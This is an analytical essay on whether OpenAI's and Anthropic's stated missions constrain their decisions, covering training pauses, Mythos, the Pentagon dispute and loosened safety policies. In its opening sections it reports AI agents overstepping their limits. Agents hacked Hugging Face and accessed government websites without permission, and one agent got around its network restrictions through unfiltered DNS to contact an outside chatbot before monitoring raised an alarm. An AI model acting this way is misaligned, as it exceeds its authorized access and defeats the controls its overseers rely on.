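OpenAI first held back a model on safety grounds in 2019, when it delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator. Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, recalls that this felt like theater because OpenAI, still a nonprofit with no product to sell, had nothing at stake. GPT-2 also turned out to be fairly harmless.

OpenAI had much more to lose in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other workloads also stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

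The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to look up information got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. It used DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, which OpenAI had not filtered properly. According to Beijing Business Today, the company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its newest models, as well as internal work in which the models used tools. It also abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives October 1 as the end of this pause.

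During the pause, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI's researchers worried that it would do unauthorized things in the process.

These decisions cost OpenAI money, but probably not much. ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies use OpenAI's models kept running, so most of the company's revenue was safe. OpenAI hasn't published the cost of the abandoned training run.

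The pauses also came during a shortage of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11 OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because existing customers were using so much capacity. There is no evidence that the shortage caused the September pause, and a company can't always switch its training chips to serving customers. But pausing training is a smaller sacrifice when customers are waiting for capacity that the idle chips might provide.

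OpenAI also had strong legal and political reasons to stop. Its agents had broken into another company's systems and accessed government websites without permission, which would make any company fear lawsuits and new regulation. Some OpenAI employees had resigned. The company announced the Astra delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A careful board at an ordinary corporation could have approved all of these steps to protect the business.

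### Who made the decisions at OpenAI

In its public explanations for the 2026 pauses, OpenAI mentions researchers and safety staff but not directors. Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is dangerous, an internal advisory group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether to release the model, and the Safety and Security Committee can step in.

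The OpenAI Foundation says that committee governs safety practices across all of OpenAI, so it would be surprising if nobody consulted it about a pause this large. But no public record shows that the committee or either board ordered one.

The rules OpenAI introduced in August leave the first response to employees. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. The rule is sensible, partly because it doesn't depend on gathering part-time directors within the hour. But because employees will make these decisions, we will learn nothing from many future pauses about how directors understand the mission.

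The two delays that Zico Kolter described at the Musk trial are more promising evidence. A formal request for a delay suggests that management would otherwise have released the models sooner, which is the kind of disagreement the test is meant to find.

However, by Kolter's account nobody resisted, so executives may have been happy to wait another week for a few more tests. If they instead gave up an important launch they badly wanted, this would be the best example of a binding purpose at any AI developer, but the public record doesn't show which happened.

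### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

Anthropic's best-known sacrifice concerns Mythos, a class of models that are unusually good at finding security flaws in software. One of them found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but initially gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 9 the company released Fable 5 to the general public with stronger safeguards and reserved Mythos 5 for vetted partners.

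Dario Amodei says the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay. He hasn't given a dollar figure, but we can make a rough estimate. According to Mowshowitz, revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 45% more than in the second. That implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $3.9 billion a month. If an earlier release would have raised revenue by an illustrative 5%, four months of delay cost nearly $800 million.

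The stated reason was cybersecurity, since criminals could have used the models to break into hospitals and banks before anyone fixed the flaws. Preventing that plainly fits Anthropic's purpose, but nothing public shows that its directors discussed the certificate or even voted on the release. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring such decisions to go to the board.

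An ordinary company might have made the same decision. A wave of cyberattacks using its product would bring lawsuits and scare away business customers. Anthropic was also short of computing power that spring because demand had grown faster than it expected, and limiting access to a large model kept that demand down. Calling a model too dangerous to release is also effective advertising. Anthropic could have had all these motives and still been sincerely concerned about safety.

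The founders' history makes the third condition even harder to meet. They left OpenAI in 2020 and have promoted their own approach to AI safety ever since. They would plausibly have held Mythos back even if Anthropic had been a conventional corporation.

Anthropic's trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release of Mythos. "Encouraged" could mean that they changed the minds of executives who had planned to sell it widely, or that they liked a plan for limited release that the executives had already made. The first would matter much more, since the trustees' whole job is to protect the company's purpose.

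### Products and money that Anthropic gave up

In October 2026 Amodei listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had been commercially costly but good for safety. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticized Anthropic's record. Mowshowitz (2026), who reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the decisions were costly but thinks that legitimate considerations besides safety compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

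One such decision was Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies controlled from China. Amodei has said that cutting them off cost the company several hundred million dollars, then a significant part of its revenue. He presents this as a safety measure, since he doesn't want authoritarian governments to have the most powerful AI. The refusal also fits US policy and makes it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from Claude.

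Another was the strictness of the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. They sometimes block legitimate biologists, and Amodei says competitors use this as a selling point against Anthropic. The company does seem to be losing business it could easily have kept. But a single terrorist attack planned with Claude could cost it far more than those customers are worth, so an ordinary board could defend the filters too.

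Anthropic also states in its S-1 that it forgoes models that generate images and video. This is limited evidence that its mission changed a decision, because staying out of a market that doesn't suit the company can also be good strategy. Such models need a lot of computing power, and Anthropic makes most of its money from programmers and other business users. To count the choice as a sacrifice, one would need a forecast showing that Anthropic expected to profit from these products.

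The pledge of stock is harder to explain commercially. Bilanz reports that about a week before Anthropic published its S-1, the company announced it would put 5% of its stock into a fund that could give to charities or support its mission in other ways. That stock is worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Directors presumably voted on the pledge, since a Delaware board has to approve issuing new stock.

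An ordinary corporation can also give to charity. Around the time of its 2004 listing, Google said it would devote roughly 1% of its stock to philanthropy. But Delaware courts expect an ordinary company's gifts to be reasonable in size and connected in some way to its interests. A board would find it harder to justify a $75 billion gift by those standards than a small donation to a local food bank. Anthropic's PBC status probably made its directors more comfortable with the pledge.

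But a certificate can make a decision easier without forcing it. The founders had promised to give away 80% of their own stock, so they clearly didn't need a certificate to persuade them that giving was worthwhile. The timing also helped Anthropic, which was about to ask the public to trust it with record sums. And the fund's terms are loose enough to cover both vaccines, which would be a real loss to stockholders, and support for Anthropic's mission "in other ways", which might benefit the company.

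### The Pentagon dispute

In 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused on February 26, writing that the company could not agree "in good conscience". He also argued that current AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

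The government responded the next day. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which could stop military contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. That put far more revenue at risk than the contract was worth.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. These early rulings concerned free speech and the government's procedures, and neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's purpose required it to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

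The decision easily meets the first condition, because the cost was high and the risk was obvious in advance. The public reasons were about conscience, reliability and democratic values. These overlap with the good of humanity, but Amodei did not say that Anthropic's directors had a legal duty to refuse.

OpenAI's behavior also suggests that a broad purpose didn't determine the outcome. Its mission is as broad as Anthropic's, and its directors must consider only that mission on safety and security issues. Yet within hours of the government's announcement, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. OpenAI concluded that it could serve humanity better by signing, although Anthropic had concluded that it had to walk away. The difference seems to have come from the companies' leaders, and perhaps from the details of the two contracts.

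Amodei might well have refused even if Anthropic had been an ordinary company. He had written about these dangers for years, and many of his employees would have been furious if he had given in. The refusal also won Anthropic admirers among consumers. That makes it difficult to attribute the refusal to the certificate of incorporation, though it doesn't make the refusal insincere, since few companies would take on the Pentagon for publicity.

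### Safety promises that Anthropic and OpenAI loosened

If a company's stated purpose constrained its directors, the effect should be easiest to see when its leaders want to relax its safety rules. Both companies have relaxed their rules, and there is no sign that their purposes made this harder.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its main set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risks. The original 2023 version committed the company to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risks. Calvin objected that Anthropic had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on how it uses its models internally.

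Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because a company that writes detailed rules for future technology will get some of them wrong. But Anthropic could have corrected those rules and kept the promise to stop.

OpenAI had taken a similar step in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would do so openly and only after checking that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The revision still made OpenAI's standards depend partly on those of its least careful competitor.

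Anthropic has taken much the same view of slowing down. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, but Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own and otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. The company also tells investors that it will lose to its competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. At a staff meeting, Altman also raised the idea of a voluntary pause, but he wanted to coordinate it with competitors.

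A serious argument supports this position. Suppose three companies are building equally dangerous models. If one stops for six months while the other two continue, the world is only slightly safer, and the company that stopped loses money, researchers and influence over the rules. If all three stop, the risk drops much further and none falls behind the others. Amodei believes that a responsible company has to stay at the frontier to influence the rest, and if he is right, stopping alone could harm humanity.

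This argument can justify almost any decision to keep going. A joint slowdown does little to weaken any company's position against its competitors, so supporting one doesn't show that a company will make sacrifices for its purpose. Slowing down when competitors refuse to would be better evidence, but the third version of Anthropic's policy gives its leaders more freedom to continue in that situation.

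Their directors may have weighed all this carefully and concluded that the new policies were better for the world. But directors who only wanted to keep up with competitors could have approved the same policies, and the purpose is broad enough that they could have given the same explanation.

It is also becoming harder to tell whether a company keeps its safety commitments because of its stated mission or because the law requires it to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is meant to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and to summarize the company's safety practices under the European Union's code of practice.

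### When the government decides

A government order can clearly bind an AI developer. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, presumably those two. Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 that year at the government's request.

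We don't need minutes or testimony to see that the order to Anthropic meets a version of the test. The company had just decided to release the models, and it would not have withdrawn them three days later without the order. Even a sincere belief among the directors that the release was good for humanity would have made no difference.

None of the voluntary cases allows such a clear comparison of before and after. Anthropic's own limits on Mythos lasted much longer than the government's 19-day order, and may well have done more good. But Anthropic decided when to start them, which partners to admit and when the safeguards were good enough, and it could have ended the limits at any time without asking anyone.

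A government can also be wrong about what is safe, or use its power for political reasons, as the Pentagon dispute suggests. That is a reason for companies to have some principles of their own, but those principles are still easier to ignore than a government order.

### Legal cover or constraint?

In these cases, the purpose may have legally protected leaders who already wanted to act responsibly, so that they could turn down money without worrying that stockholders would sue them. It may instead have constrained them, making them give up money they would otherwise have taken.

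Legal cover fits Anthropic's record better. The company's leaders publicly supported every costly decision on Amodei's list, and no Anthropic executive is known to have wanted to do something profitable and lost an argument about the certificate.

When Anthropic explained why it created the trust, it wrote that PBC status makes it "legally permissible" for directors to balance the public's interests against stockholders', but doesn't make directors directly accountable to the other people their decisions affect.

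The listing gave the directors another kind of protection. In its S-1, Anthropic warns that it may make decisions "that may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", according to a September 2026 Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post. Investors will therefore find it difficult to claim that they expected the company to put profit first.

But even without PBC status, the business judgment rule would have protected a board that delayed Mythos or refused the Pentagon's terms, as long as the board could connect the decision to the company's long-term value. PBC status probably mattered most for the stock pledge.

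The evidence that a mission constrained decisions is somewhat stronger at OpenAI. The directors who dismissed Altman held out despite severe consequences, and the safety committee asked for delays that management hadn't already made. In May 2025, under pressure from two attorneys general, OpenAI also gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control. In all three cases, people with some independence from the executives had the power to obstruct them. The mission gave those people a reason to use that power, but similar words in Anthropic's certificate have not visibly stopped its executives from doing anything.

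Those who read the purpose as a constraint can reply that the founders wrote it for a future in which they have changed their minds or left. If so, it is too early to expect much evidence, because Anthropic's founders still run the company and it has been listed for only about two weeks. That is a reasonable answer for Anthropic, but only if the purpose would constrain the directors in a real conflict, and how easily Anthropic has changed its safety policy is not encouraging.

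### What would settle the question

Board minutes could separate the two readings, particularly if they show what management wanted before the directors discussed it.

| Evidence | Suggests legal cover | Suggests constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Management's first proposal | Delay the model | Launch the model |
| The lawyers' advice | The purpose allows a delay | A launch might breach the directors' duty |
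| The directors' discussion | They agree with management and cite the purpose | They reject the proposal because of the purpose |
| Management's reaction | Relief | Objections, or a request to reconsider |

The date of the evidence also matters. An email written before a launch was in doubt is more credible than a speech given after the company decided to wait. A sales forecast that the directors saw before the vote is more credible too, because it would show what they thought they were giving up.

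For Mythos, the most useful document would be the release plan that executives first showed the trustees. If it proposed selling the model to everyone in March, the trustees probably changed the outcome. For the Pentagon dispute, it would help to know whether any director wanted to accept the government's terms and how the others replied. At OpenAI, one could compare the committee's two written requests with management's planned release dates. The records behind the September pause might show whether Kolter's committee asked for it or heard about it afterward.

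Testimony under oath could provide some of the missing evidence. A lawyer could ask each director whether they would have voted the same way at a company with no stated purpose. Most would have an incentive to say no, because that answer would make them and the company look principled. A director who had opposed the delay would be a more convincing witness, as would an executive who lost money because of it.

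AI developers are unlikely to disclose much of this voluntarily. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance because the law requires so little disclosure. Kolter described the two delays only because Musk had sued. Anthropic's stockholders can ask to inspect its minutes, but they would probably have to keep what they read confidential.

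Board minutes may be weak evidence that the mission changed a decision. Since *Drakes Landing*, law firms have been telling PBC boards to record how they considered all three interests, so the minutes of almost any decision may soon mention the purpose. A profitable proposal that the directors rejected because of the purpose, over the objections of the people who made it, would be much stronger evidence.
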